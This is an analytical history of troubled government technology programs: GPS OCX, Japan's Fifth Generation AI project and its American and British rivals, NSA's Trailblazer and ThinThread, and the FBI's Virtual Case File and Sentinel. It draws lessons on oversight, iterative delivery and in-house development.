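Raytheon did poor work. It put off difficult tasks, used open-source code without checking that it met the security rules, and found defects faster than it could fix them. Its programmers worked on computers with different hardware and settings, so software that ran on one setup often needed reworking to run on another. Raytheon replied that the Air Force had asked for several setups to save money on hardware. It also estimated that nearly two-thirds of the requirements had changed between August 2011 and mid-2012,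 which would have hurt any contractor.

A 2015 Pentagon review identified five root causes: an unrealistic schedule, Raytheon's weak engineering practices, misunderstood security requirements, a complicated incentive system, and high turnover among government staff. Only the engineering practices were Raytheon's responsibility alone. Space Force officials blamed Raytheon more after the cancellation, but by then they had an obvious interest in doing so.

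**Government oversight.** The Air Force ignored good warnings about delays. In February 2012 an independent team predicted that Block 1 would be 24 months late. Two months later the Air Force told Pentagon leaders to expect an 11-month delay. In October 2014 another independent review predicted delivery in November 2020, but the Air Force soon settled on July 2019. Even the independent review's date turned out to be almost five years too early.

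These reviewers could only advise, whereas Samuel Phillips, who took a review team to Apollo's main spacecraft contractor in 1965, was also running the program. When GAO recommended a deeper independent review of OCX, the Pentagon agreed with the recommendation but said it was already doing enough. Official reports on OCX remained positive for years. The Pentagon described OCX as "performing well" at the end of 2021, and used the same words a year later in the report that disclosed the 50 percent pass rates.

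Weak oversight probably explains why the program lasted 16 years after Raytheon won the contract, though it did not cause the bad code. In 2016 officials decided against termination because they thought they would then need another new system. Ten years later the Space Force chose to improve its existing system, which the Air Force had started doing in 2016.

**Delivery all at once.** Tom Ainsworth, the official who recommended the cancellation, blamed "complex 'all or nothing' system deliveries." He was partly right, but Raytheon did use iterative development. It brought few of the usual benefits because nobody was using the early versions to fly satellites, and Raytheon pushed hard problems into the next version. After the 2016 crisis, the program also merged Block 2 into Block 1 because analysts found that a single delivery would be cheaper, so even more of the system had to work on the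 first day.

One part of OCX reached users before the rest. In 2011 the Pentagon told the Air Force to create a separate piece, called Block 0, with the functions needed to launch and check new satellites. Raytheon delivered it in 2017, almost three years late, and it has supported GPS III launches since December 2018. The split forced Raytheon to rework its plans two years into the job. But the same company, under the same security rules and government managers, produced something useful when the piece was small enough and a launch depended on it.

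All-at-once delivery therefore best explains why the program spent so much and left so little behind. It explains the overruns less convincingly, since Block 0 was late too. Bad engineering and unrealistic plans would have made OCX expensive in any form, but with smaller deliveries the Air Force might have discovered the problems years earlier and kept the parts that worked.

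## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its American and British rivals, 1982–1993

Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Unlike Raytheon's engineers on OCX, it had no older system that already did most of what the new one had to do. The project is the closest early precedent for a government frontier AI lab, since a state picked an approach to AI, set up an institute to pursue it and hoped to lead the world. Eleven years later, the institute had met its main speed target, but almost nobody outside it was using the results.

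### Why Japan's government bet on logic

In the 1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped pay for a consortium of rival companies working on denser computer chips. *A Historical Comparative Study on Government-Funded R&D Projects* (Yasunaga and Manabe, 2003) treats it as one of three representative government projects in the field.

By 1979 Japanese computers were about as good as anyone's, and officials wanted the next project to produce original science, even at some risk of failure. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an account of the planning by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro recalls in *Report* (1992) that officials also wanted to answer the complaint that Japan lived off other countries' research. A committee and its subcommittees met well over a hundred times between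 1979 and 1981. They considered options including supercomputers, workstations and large databases, and settled on a machine based on logic programming that would use many processors at once to reason from stored knowledge.

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. This is a complete program in Prolog, the best-known logic language:

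```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, dee).
parent(bob, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first three lines mean that Ann is a parent of Bob and Dee, and that Bob is a parent of Cal. The last line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

Suppose a user asks for a grandchild of Ann by typing `grandparent(ann, W)`. The computer matches the question to the rule, so it must find a child of Ann and then a child of that child. It tries Bob, finds that Bob is a parent of Cal, and answers "Cal." If it had tried Dee first, it would have found that Dee has no children, then gone back and tried Bob.

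The answer doesn't depend on whether the computer tries Bob or Dee first, so two processors could try them at the same time. This is called parallel processing, and it was rare when most computers had a single processor that worked one step at a time. The committee hoped logic programming would make computers better at reasoning and give them a natural way to divide the work.

Engineers measured the speed of these systems in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. One inference is roughly one step of matching a question to a fact or rule, so finding Cal through Bob takes three inferences. The committee wanted, within ten years, a prototype with 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences per second. The best Prolog systems of the time made about 40,000, according to Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*.

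### The institute and its machines

In 1982 MITI and Japanese companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. The ICL Technical Journal (1987) reported that eight large firms lent ICOT most of its staff. These researchers normally stayed three years, then returned to their companies, which sent younger replacements. The research leaders mostly stayed throughout, but Warren understood that they could not choose most of their staff.

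ICOT had only 90 members in fiscal 1991, while another 500 people worked on the project at subcontracted companies, according to *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994). MITI paid for everything and had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. It spent about 8 billion yen on basic technologies in the first three years and 22 billion on subsystems in the next four. The full prototype cost another 21 billion over three years, and MITI then added an eleventh year for evaluation and improvements. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million at about 130 yen to the dollar. The yen was much weaker in 1982, so the early spending was worth less in dollars at the time.

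The researchers first built a workstation with one processor designed for a version of Prolog. Prolog was harder to run on many processors, because going back to try an alternative is difficult once hundreds of them have acted on each other's partial answers. Kazunori Ueda designed a new language, GHC, in which a rule can have a test attached. Once a rule passes its test, the computer commits to it and drops the alternatives. ICOT built its main language, KL1, around this idea.

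KL1 was much easier to run on many processors, but it lacked Prolog's built-in search. In the family example, a program that committed to Dee would never find Cal unless the programmer had written the search by hand.

In the last stage, ICOT and its partner companies built five models of a "parallel inference machine" to run KL1. ICOT's *What is PIM?* describes the largest as designed for 512 processors. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* counts about 1,000 processors "in total," which must include more than one machine. Warren reports that ICOT passed 100 million inferences per second, at least 2,500 times the speed of the best Prolog systems at the start of the project, though he adds that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog. When the project ended, the top of the target range, a billion inferences per second, was still forecast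 for around 2000.

ICOT met the low end of its speed target, and arguably its processor target, only slightly late. Few of the programs in this history did as well against their original baselines.

The project also produced a program that proved theorems. Its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which is hard to achieve when nobody can predict which lines of reasoning will grow. ICOT and Australian researchers used it to settle some open problems in algebra. Another program took the facts of a criminal case and worked out possible judgments from the penal code and earlier cases. Others compared protein sequences and helped design chips.

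### Why almost nobody used the results

Near the end of the project, a committee set up by MITI concluded that the results had high academic value but were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell them within a few years. MITI let ICOT give its software away, and in August 1992 ICOT released 77 programs on the internet. But many of the large programs were written in KL1 and ran only on ICOT's own machines, which hardly anybody had.

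By 1992 there was little reason to want one of ICOT's machines. Keith Clark pointed out in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) that new Prolog software on $5,000 workstations ran about as fast as ICOT's special single-processor machines. The workstations also ran all the other software people depended on. Warren thought that parallel computers already on the market might come close to ICOT's parallel machines if someone ported the software to them.

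ICOT did this itself in a two-year follow-on project, releasing a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations in November 1993. It ran at 3.7 million inferences per second on a workstation made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Twenty-seven such workstations would match the 100 million inferences per second that ICOT had taken a decade to reach, ignoring the work of coordinating them.

Special hardware loses its advantage over ordinary processors unless its designers keep improving it at the same rate. If ordinary processors become four times faster every three years, a special machine that starts out four times faster and isn't improved will lose its lead in three years. Companies that sell millions of ordinary processors can afford to keep improving them, but a research institute with a few hundred customers, or none, can't afford to improve its special machine as quickly.

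KL1 was also unpleasant to use. Warren judged it too low-level for most users, who had to work out for themselves how to divide a job among processors. He also thought it was too high-level to be an efficient foundation for other languages. Clark complained that ICOT had not documented its programs well enough for outsiders to repeat its results, though he admitted that researchers hate writing documentation and that ICOT's researchers had probably had no time for it.

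Even a machine 2,500 times faster did not speed up the work of putting knowledge into it. Someone has to type in the facts about Ann's family before a computer can reason about them. For the legal program, someone had to turn statutes and past cases into formal statements, and Uchida reports that improving the program required many more of both. It also required help from lawyers, which was harder to arrange than help from biologists because lawyers had less in common with computer scientists.

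Shapiro thought ICOT had shown that its approach was practical, but not that it was superior. He blamed this partly on a lack of time, because the machines came late, but mostly on an "artificial setup" in which researchers chose the applications. He wanted people to build the programs they needed in the places where they would use them. He also agreed with other reviewers that the software would die without continued support. ICOT closed in March 1995, and according to the FGCS Digital Archive, some of the programs cannot run on current computers.

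### The case for the project

Many of the experts who reviewed the project in 1992 thought well of it. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called it "an outstanding success." Warren, despite his criticisms, called it a considerable success and rated its research as equal to that of the best comparable institutes in America and Europe.

These reviewers knew the subject well, but they were hardly neutral. Bibel had shared the vision behind the project since 1979. Clark and Shapiro had helped develop the earlier languages that inspired GHC, and Warren's group was building a rival system that corrected exactly the faults he found in KL1. Because the reviewers had spent their careers on logic programming, they were not the best judges of whether a government should have invested in it, and their criticisms are more convincing than their praise.

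The project's effect on people is easier to verify. About 30 researchers from ICOT and its partner companies moved to major Japanese universities between 1991 and 1993, and many earned doctorates for their work on the project. The *ICOT Evaluation Report*, by someone who had worked alongside ICOT's staff, says ICOT brought together engineers from competing companies, put them in touch with universities and gave them e-mail, all unusual in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. By late 1994, people at 2,200 sites in 45 countries had downloaded ICOT's free software. Some surely only looked at it, but dozens of universities taught parallel programming with the workstation version of KL1.

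Defenders also say that critics measured the project against goals it never had. The Japanese plan did not include any commercial products or domination of the world economy. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts much of the blame on Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of AI. Feigenbaum spoke at the Tokyo conference where Japan announced the project in 1981, praised it and called for more international collaboration. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments to warn of a Japanese threat. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck wrote that Japan's plan could turn the United States into "the first great postindustrial agrarian society." In Garvey's view, Feigenbaum was trying to revive funding for AI, which had lost much of its government money after earlier promises failed.

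This is fair, but the Japanese did hype the project. Warren describes the original plan as "rather broad and fuzzy, with some apparently grandiose objectives," and thinks it raised expectations that no project could have met. Even a project with the modest goal of contributing to science needs other scientists to use its work.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing

Alarm about Japan helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, get more money for computing. From 1983 to 1993, it spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). This was about $100 million a year, compared with roughly $38 million a year for the Japanese project. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew funding for it, so Roland and Shiman had little reason to flatter the agency.

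Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software, and see what uses they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed Congress would not pay for anything so vague. He added three military applications with deadlines: a driverless scout vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and software to help the Navy manage battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how the three turned out.

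The Army saw no urgent need for a robot scout vehicle and committed no money to its early development. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who planned the vehicle, asked computer vision researchers what they could achieve and by what date. He thought their answers were too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent." The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

Martin Marietta's eight-ton vehicle could follow a road on some days and not on others. Shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles all caused errors. When the engineers fitted a camera that turned to follow the road's curves, the vehicle swerved from side to side until it ran off. They fixed this, but the camera was so heavy that it stripped the gears of its mount whenever the vehicle braked hard. *ARPA and SCI*, a review that quotes the later chapters of Roland and Shiman at length, shows that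 the schedule of public demonstrations made things worse, because Martin Marietta increasingly worked on whatever the next demonstration required and neglected more general abilities.

The same review calls the vehicles direct ancestors of DARPA's driverless-car races in the 2000s, which helped start today's industry. That may be true, but the project had promised the Army a scout vehicle, and this other benefit would have come twenty years late.

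DARPA gave Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft $22 million in total to develop a pilot's assistant, and both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped to win a contract for a new fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised a simulated pilot how to evade an attack. It took three hours to do thirty minutes' worth of computing, but this was not a serious concern because everyone expected much faster computers within a few years. The bigger problem was that the software could not reliably recognize certain maneuvers or predict where they would lead. Around 1991 it became clear that the system would never reach a cockpit.

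For the battle management project, the Navy shared the cost and gave the developers a room near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The software received the same live data as the headquarters but could not interfere with real operations. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first program went in for testing in June 1986, and by 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning that had taken 15 hours.

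Shapiro later recommended this kind of setting to ICOT. The Navy's project also involved iterative development with real users, which OCX lacked. But the Navy's task was easier than driving across a battlefield, so good management was not the only reason it succeeded.

All three applications were supposed to use expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by following a large set of if-then rules. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second, in a general-purpose system that would serve every application. Computers became fast enough, but writing the rules remained slow. In the early 1970s the medical program MYCIN had taken twenty person-years to reach 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Better tools could speed up the writing, but large sets of rules also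 became hard to understand and control. After four years DARPA was preparing to end its contracts with the two companies developing the general-purpose system.

Parallel computing went much better. DARPA paid for several competing designs, including the Connection Machine, which linked thousands of very simple processors. It also supported MOSIS, a service that let researchers and students e-mail a chip design and get a working chip within about two months for a few hundred dollars. MOSIS handled 1,880 projects in 1989. The company that made the Connection Machine later failed, and modern computers look quite different, but this research showed that machines with thousands of processors could work and that customers would buy them. DARPA gradually shifted to "high performance computing" and stopped promising machine intelligence.

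Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the promised machine intelligence but did produce some remarkable technology. One planning program, DART, helped organize military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's director at the time said that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's spending on AI within months. He had an interest in saying so, and the claim is hard to check, but even a fraction of that saving would cover a good part of Strategic Computing's cost.

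### Britain's Alvey Programme

Britain responded to Japan's project with the five-year Alvey Programme. Garvey puts its cost at $500 million, about as much per year as Strategic Computing. Unlike ICOT, Alvey focused its software work on methods, theories and tools for programmers. According to the ICL Technical Journal, published by the British computer maker ICL, Alvey's planners recognized that customers buy whole systems, but they chose this focus because Britain knew more about writing software than about engineering whole systems.

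Better tools can help many companies, whichever machines they sell, and can remain useful when one type of computer loses popularity. But they are hard to evaluate. ICOT had promised a speed that anyone could measure, whereas no single test could show whether Alvey had made British programmers better.

The Fifth Generation project's clearest benefit may have been to the organization of research in Europe. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven recalls that European companies and universities had very little contact before 1981, even within one country. He credits the Japanese conference with changing how European governments organized research. If he is right, this influence on Japan's competitors was one of the project's largest effects.

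Garvey complains that nobody judged the Western programs by the standard they applied to Japan's. He quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the program a success because "We've got the money." His complaint is too broad, since Roland and Shiman wrote a whole book comparing Strategic Computing with its promises. But the Fifth Generation did become a standard example of failure, while Alvey, which cost more per year, is mostly forgotten.

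### Committing to one approach

When Groves did not know how best to make bomb material, he paid for several methods at once. MITI also paid for some variety, since its five parallel machines used different processors and connected them in different ways. But all five ran KL1, so comparing them could show which design suited KL1 best, not whether KL1 was a good idea.

Participants disagree about how rigid the project was. ICOT's own account stresses that ICOT planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and ICOT did replace Prolog when it proved unsuitable. Warren says the fixed duration, milestones and promised hardware left too little room to change direction, and that such a framework suits industrial development better than basic research. Both descriptions are probably accurate. ICOT could change how it built logic machines but could not easily stop building them.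 Once one group was designing hardware for KL1 and another was writing all the software in it, a different choice would have meant starting again on both.

DARPA had made a similar mistake by letting every application depend on expert systems. It suffered less because it had also funded competing parallel computers and eight contractors working on speech recognition, so when one line of research failed, others were worth continuing.

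Backing a wider range of approaches would not have produced general machine intelligence by 1992. Today's frontier models learn from enormous amounts of data instead of following rules that people wrote. *ARPA and SCI* cites the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of this method, that the computers of the 1980s were thousands of times too slow for it and the data sets thousands of times too small. MITI's committee could hardly have known in 1981 that this method would eventually succeed.

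ICOT could have made a wrong choice less expensive by writing its reasoning software for ordinary computers from the start. The software would have run faster every year as other companies paid to improve their machines, and anyone with a workstation could have tried it. Warren thought that ICOT put too much of its effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the reasoning software that was the point of the project.

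## NSA's Trailblazer and the FBI's Virtual Case File, 2000–2012

By the late 1990s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, collected far more than its staff could read. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept much of its information in paper files that agents in other cities couldn't search. Each agency hired the same contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), to build a large system to fix its problem, and both projects failed. In each agency a small group of employees built an alternative. The NSA's managers rejected their employees' system, while the FBI's managers eventually gave the whole job to their own staff.

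### The flood of data at NSA

NSA used crude tools to decide which messages to keep, selecting them mainly by origin and keywords (Gorman, 2006, *System error*). The Baltimore Sun investigation drew on interviews with 25 intelligence professionals, some of whom compared the method to sorting mail by looking only at the envelopes. NSA threw away about 95 percent of what it gathered without converting it into readable text or sound, and sent the rest to whichever division seemed responsible. A message sent to the Latin America division might never reach an analyst following a terrorist group financed by Latin American drug smugglers.

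Michael Hayden, an Air Force general, became NSA's director in 1999 and launched Trailblazer that year. The system would convert all its input into text or sound, look for patterns and connections between people, forward important messages automatically, and store the results in a database that any analyst could search. NSA planned to build it mostly from commercial technology and have a first working version in fiscal 2009, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004).

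Hayden thought NSA had fallen behind commercial technology and needed help from industry. Two months after he launched Trailblazer, the computers at NSA's headquarters failed for three and a half days, which supported his view. But the agency had long built its own machines. Government codebreakers had designed a computer called Abner, which went into service in 1952, the year NSA was founded. Hayden later wrote that when NSA asked companies for things nobody had done yet, the companies were at best not much better or faster than its own people.

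### ThinThread

Some of those people had been working on the problem since 1996, according to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). That year, a team under Ed Loomis, an NSA computer systems designer, began developing a prototype called GrandMaster. Internet messages travel in small packets, so the software had to reassemble each message before it could pick out the important ones. ThinThread succeeded GrandMaster, and Bill Binney, a senior technical official, built the part that analyzed what the system collected.

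ThinThread relied heavily on metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. If a known suspect wrote to a stranger who wrote to two other people, the program could flag that chain without anyone reading millions of unrelated messages. It encrypted Americans' communications and discarded most of the rest. Trailblazer's planners wanted to store far more and search it later.

Diane Roark, a Republican staff member on the House Intelligence Committee, helped steer about $3 million to ThinThread. In November 2000 the team installed a prototype at Yakima, a listening station in Washington State. NSA stopped developing ThinThread in August 2001, according to a Cato Institute article, though in March 2002 testers were still preparing a version for wider use.

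### How Trailblazer grew

Trailblazer's launch coincided with a reorganization of NSA. Gorman reports that managers rushed to have their programs redefined as part of Trailblazer, because Hayden favored it and would presumably protect it from budget cuts. The initial plan had more than 1,000 priority items. Three divisions ran the program in turn, and each changed the design. The system needed a common format to sort data from so many sources, but nobody defined one. After the September 11 attacks, Hayden pushed for faster results and Congress added money, which left less time to correct these mistakes.

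NSA planned to acquire Trailblazer iteratively, through what the Pentagon's auditors called "a series of spiral developments." But six years after the launch, the agency had a few isolated tools and detailed diagrams that covered most of a wall.

Hayden put his deputy, William Black, in charge of Trailblazer. Black had spent four decades at NSA, left to join SAIC in 1997, and returned in 2000. He insisted on making every key decision, but officials told Gorman that he had too many other duties to pay close attention to the program. In 2002 SAIC won an initial $280 million to begin building the system. Loomis thought the ties between NSA's leaders and SAIC were "clearly an ethical problem." The ties gave people reason to doubt that NSA would judge SAIC's work strictly, though they don't prove that Black favored his former employer.

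NSA supervised Trailblazer poorly in any case. In 2003 its inspector general reported that NSA had overpaid some contract employees, could not monitor its early contractors' progress, and had signed contracts with no limit on labor costs. Congress then barred the agency from signing large contracts without the Pentagon's approval. NSA brought in IBM to lead the project around the end of 2004. Keith Alexander, who succeeded Hayden in 2005, wanted "smaller steps, more rapidly done," and NSA eventually canceled Trailblazer.

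### What the two systems cost

Gorman's sources estimated that Trailblazer had cost $1.2 billion by January 2006. *State sanctioned secrecy* (Eddington, 2020) gives a lower figure of at least $696 million. Patrick Eddington is a former CIA analyst and a persistent critic of NSA, but the figure came from NSA itself, which disclosed it under pressure from a lawsuit he had brought.

The $1.2 billion and $696 million figures cover different periods. The $696 million covers only October 2001 to September 2005, about $174 million a year. At that rate, the two years before and the four months after would add roughly $400 million, for a total of about $1.1 billion. NSA probably spent less in the early years, before SAIC started construction, so $1.2 billion may be too high. The full cost is still classified.

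As emptywheel (2011) pointed out, these figures aren't directly comparable to ThinThread's $3 million, though ThinThread's supporters often compare them. According to a government filing, Trailblazer was meant to work across more platforms, while ThinThread had features that Trailblazer lacked, including privacy protections. The $3 million paid for a prototype for one site, not a finished system for an agency of about 40,000 people.

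### The audit and NSA's reply

In September 2002 Roark, Loomis, Binney and a former NSA analyst named Kirk Wiebe complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about fraud and waste. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager, gave the auditors documents. The auditors' report, dated December 15, 2004, largely supported the complaint. The watchdog group POGO obtained the first public copy in 2011, and its *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes the auditors' conclusion that NSA might be developing "a less capable long-term digital network exploitation solution" that would take longer and cost much more. Eddington's *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (2017) quotes a less redacted copy, which describes ThinThread as "a less costly and more capable solution" that was ready to deploy.

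NSA's management disagreed strongly. Hayden replied that the world's most advanced codebreaking experts had studied the situation and that he trusted the agency's approach. His managers rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. They also argued that Trailblazer was meant to change NSA's culture as well as its software, and that it had already delivered significant capabilities. When they objected to the claim that Trailblazer had "wasted" money, the auditors replied that the word came from the complaint and was not their finding.

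Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because officials removed the costs, most of the technical comparison and nearly all of the recommendations before releasing the report. Eddington says that well over half of the text was still missing in 2017. Secrecy is a source of bias in any record of government programs, and here it means the public can read the auditors' conclusions but not most of their evidence.

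Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals, with good reason. The FBI raided the homes of Drake and the four who had complained, and in 2010 prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act. POGO reports that most of those charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors. The case collapsed in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

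### Whether ThinThread would have scaled

In his memoir, Hayden wrote that his best technical people found parts of ThinThread elegant but believed that "it just wouldn't scale." He said that at Yakima it took months to train the system on one target out of potentially thousands, and that it then did little better than a human and raised too many false alarms. He also wrote that NSA's lawyers considered ThinThread's collection of Americans' data illegal.

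The Cato Institute's article quotes these passages to argue against them. It cites the auditors, who disagreed with NSA about scaling and recorded a different account of the lawyers' advice. It also cites an analyst who told the auditors that ThinThread gave him intelligence he couldn't get before. His experience suggests ThinThread had some use, but it is little evidence of how the system would have handled thousands of targets.

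A better guide is the test that NSA evaluators carried out in March 2002, which the Department of Defense Inspector General summarized. The evaluators thought the team's development methods were effective. They reported "no technical issues that would prevent" ThinThread from doing something, but a redaction hides what. They were much less happy with the system's documentation, maintenance and operation. It had no user manual, and without clear specifications nobody could determine whether it had succeeded or failed. One person maintained part of it and made changes when users phoned or e-mailed, which worked only because there were few users. When something broke, an operator had to be present to fix it.

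These are normal faults in a prototype, and money and staff could have fixed most of them. But they mean that ThinThread was less ready than its supporters claimed and would have cost far more than $3 million to deploy widely. Hayden also wanted a system for all communications, and ThinThread dealt only with the internet. NSA could reasonably have doubted that ThinThread would replace Trailblazer, but it had a strong case for funding a larger trial, which would have cost little compared with SAIC's contract.

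ThinThread's developers also claim that it could have prevented the September 11 attacks. Loomis told FRONTLINE that the attacks might have been averted. Drake says that when he later ran ThinThread on NSA's existing data, it found signs of the plot that other systems had missed, and that managers suppressed the study.

Nobody outside NSA can check this, and finding a plot is easier once people know what to look for. NSA's databases held more than 30 hints of the attack that nobody acted on. SpaceDaily recounts that on September 10, 2001, NSA intercepted messages in Arabic that referred to the next day as "zero" day, and translated them on September 12. ThinThread might have led NSA to translate those messages sooner. But the quoted words didn't identify a target, and someone would still have had to connect them with what other agencies knew.

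The Intercept reports that NSA put some of ThinThread's analytic components, without the privacy protections, into the surveillance program Stellar Wind. This suggests those components could handle more than one test site, though it doesn't show that the whole system would have scaled. NSA also kept building large systems itself. In 2008 its programmers began work on Accumulo, a database that spreads huge collections of data across many computers and controls access to each item separately. They based it on a design Google had published, and in 2011 NSA released it as free software, so anyone could test whether it scaled.

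### The Virtual Case File

Before September 11, the FBI had information about people connected with the attacks and their dealings with flight schools, but it was scattered among field offices. The bureau's case management system, introduced in 1995, required dozens of typed commands for simple tasks. Many agents avoided it or had junior staff use it for them, and the official record was still on paper. After the attacks, agents in Florida sent records of the suspects to Washington by overnight delivery because they couldn't send them electronically. These details come from *How the FBI blew $1 billion on an efficiency project* (Lerner 2026).

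The FBI had begun a modernization program called Trilogy in mid-2001. The contractor DynCorp would supply new computers and a network. Another contractor, SAIC, would improve the FBI's main investigative software, at first by putting a web interface on the old case system. After the September 11 attacks, the FBI decided this was not enough, because its main job was changing from solving crimes to preventing terrorism. It asked SAIC for a completely new system, the Virtual Case File, and wanted it sooner.

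Congress kept adding money. It provided $78 million in January 2002 to speed Trilogy up, and later approved another $123 million or so. The Department of Justice Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) shows where it went:

| Part of Trilogy | Original plan | Plan by early 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and network | $238.6 million | $337.0 million |
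| Case software | $119.2 million | $170.0 million |
| Management, reserves and other | $22.0 million | $74.1 million |
| Total | $379.8 million | $581.1 million |

The case software accounts for only about a quarter of the rise from $380 million to $581 million, though people often cite the whole increase as the cost of the Virtual Case File's failure. Almost half went to the computers and network, which the FBI received. The $78 million spent on speeding up the work gained very little time, since DynCorp finished its part in April 2004, one month before the original date.

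SAIC and the FBI used waterfall development. They spent six months writing more than 800 pages of requirements, then required paperwork and meetings for any change, even to the text on a button. The FBI still made more than 400 change requests between December 2002 and December 2003. When an SAIC employee warned that the work was poor and the project was overstaffed, the FBI removed him from the project.

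SAIC delivered the software in December 2003, on the accelerated schedule, and the FBI rejected it. The search function didn't work, and some buttons had the wrong labels. SAIC blamed the changing requirements, and the FBI blamed SAIC's programming. After mediation, the FBI agreed to pay $16.4 million more for a smaller version. In January 2005, an FBI official said SAIC had completed only a tenth of the planned capability, according to Nextgov's *Audit faults VCF management* (2005). The version agents tested that winter let supervisors approve documents electronically, then loaded the documents into the old system it was supposed to replace.

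The FBI canceled the Virtual Case File in March 2005. The Department of Justice Inspector General's 2006 report on the FBI's pre-acquisition planning for the successor system puts the Virtual Case File's cost at $170 million. The FBI estimated that it had lost about $105 million, though Lerner says it reused none of SAIC's code.

The inspector general and Lerner disagree about freezing requirements. The inspector general called the FBI's requirements "poorly defined and slowly evolving" and recommended that it freeze the critical ones before signing another contract. Lerner thinks freezing them was the mistake, because the FBI could not know in advance what its agents needed. The inspector general was right that no contractor can deliver everything on one date while the requirements keep changing. But the FBI had tried to freeze its requirements, and 400 change requests suggest that it couldn't.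 Sentinel, the FBI's next attempt, tested the inspector general's advice more thoroughly.

### Sentinel

The FBI planned Sentinel in 2005 as a four-phase, $425 million project that would finish in December 2009. Only two companies bid, and in March 2006 the FBI chose Lockheed Martin. Because the FBI had supervised SAIC so loosely that it approved invoices for things that didn't exist, it insisted on strict controls this time. The first phase alone produced more than 20,000 pages of documentation.

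That phase reached users in June 2007 and, despite some problems, people across the FBI used it. It gave older systems a modern interface, much like the one the FBI had rejected as inadequate in 2001. Agents could have had something similar years earlier if the bureau had built the interface first and replaced the older systems afterwards.

Lockheed Martin's second-phase software lacked necessary forms, had no autosave, and could delete hours of work. The FBI ordered the company to stop everything except repairs. MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, estimated that at that rate Sentinel would take until 2016 and cost another $351 million. With the $405 million already spent, the total would have been $756 million.

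Meanwhile, some technically skilled FBI employees had been building their own version of Sentinel, called Lavender, without official approval. The small team showed its work to agents as it went and produced a working prototype. After the team demonstrated it to the FBI's executives, the bureau took over Sentinel's development in September 2010. Lockheed Martin had offered to finish in three years for $194 million, but the FBI thought its own staff could do it for $20 million.

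The FBI cut the number of people on Sentinel from hundreds to about 40, fewer than half of whom wrote software. Instead of sending status reports, the team showed executives every two weeks what the software could do, and it released new features directly to existing users. Civilian digital teams in Britain and the United States later worked in similar ways. One early release caused a network outage across the FBI, but the team fixed problems quickly. In one of the last tests, users rated Sentinel 8.5 out of 10.

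The FBI launched the full Sentinel system on July 1, 2012, two and a half years late, and agents adopted it immediately. In 2014 the Justice Department's inspector general found that most of the users it surveyed thought Sentinel helped the FBI's work, but that many often failed to get the results they needed from its search function. This was a serious weakness because Sentinel's main purpose was to help agents find connections between cases.

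Lerner's claim that the FBI wasted about $1 billion is also too strong. The loss on the Virtual Case File and all the Sentinel spending before the takeover total about $510 million, unadjusted for inflation. Even that figure includes the first phase of Sentinel, which people were using.

### What the in-house teams proved

Sentinel is much stronger evidence for in-house work than ThinThread, because it had to serve the whole FBI. A prototype can omit most of the work that makes a large system expensive, such as supporting thousands of users, transferring old records, and passing security reviews. ThinThread never had to do this work at full scale, while critics judged Trailblazer on whether it could.

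But the $20 million estimate for Sentinel excluded the cost of earlier work. The in-house team had the computers and network from Trilogy and a first phase that worked, and it could learn what agents wanted from nearly a decade of failed attempts. Commercial software tools had also improved. Lockheed Martin had most of these advantages too and still wanted $194 million, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

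The FBI also replaced a contractor with employees, a large team with a small one, and waterfall with iterative development all at once, so nobody can tell from this one case how much each change mattered. A small contractor that released software every two weeks might have done nearly as well, as long as someone at the FBI could judge its work.

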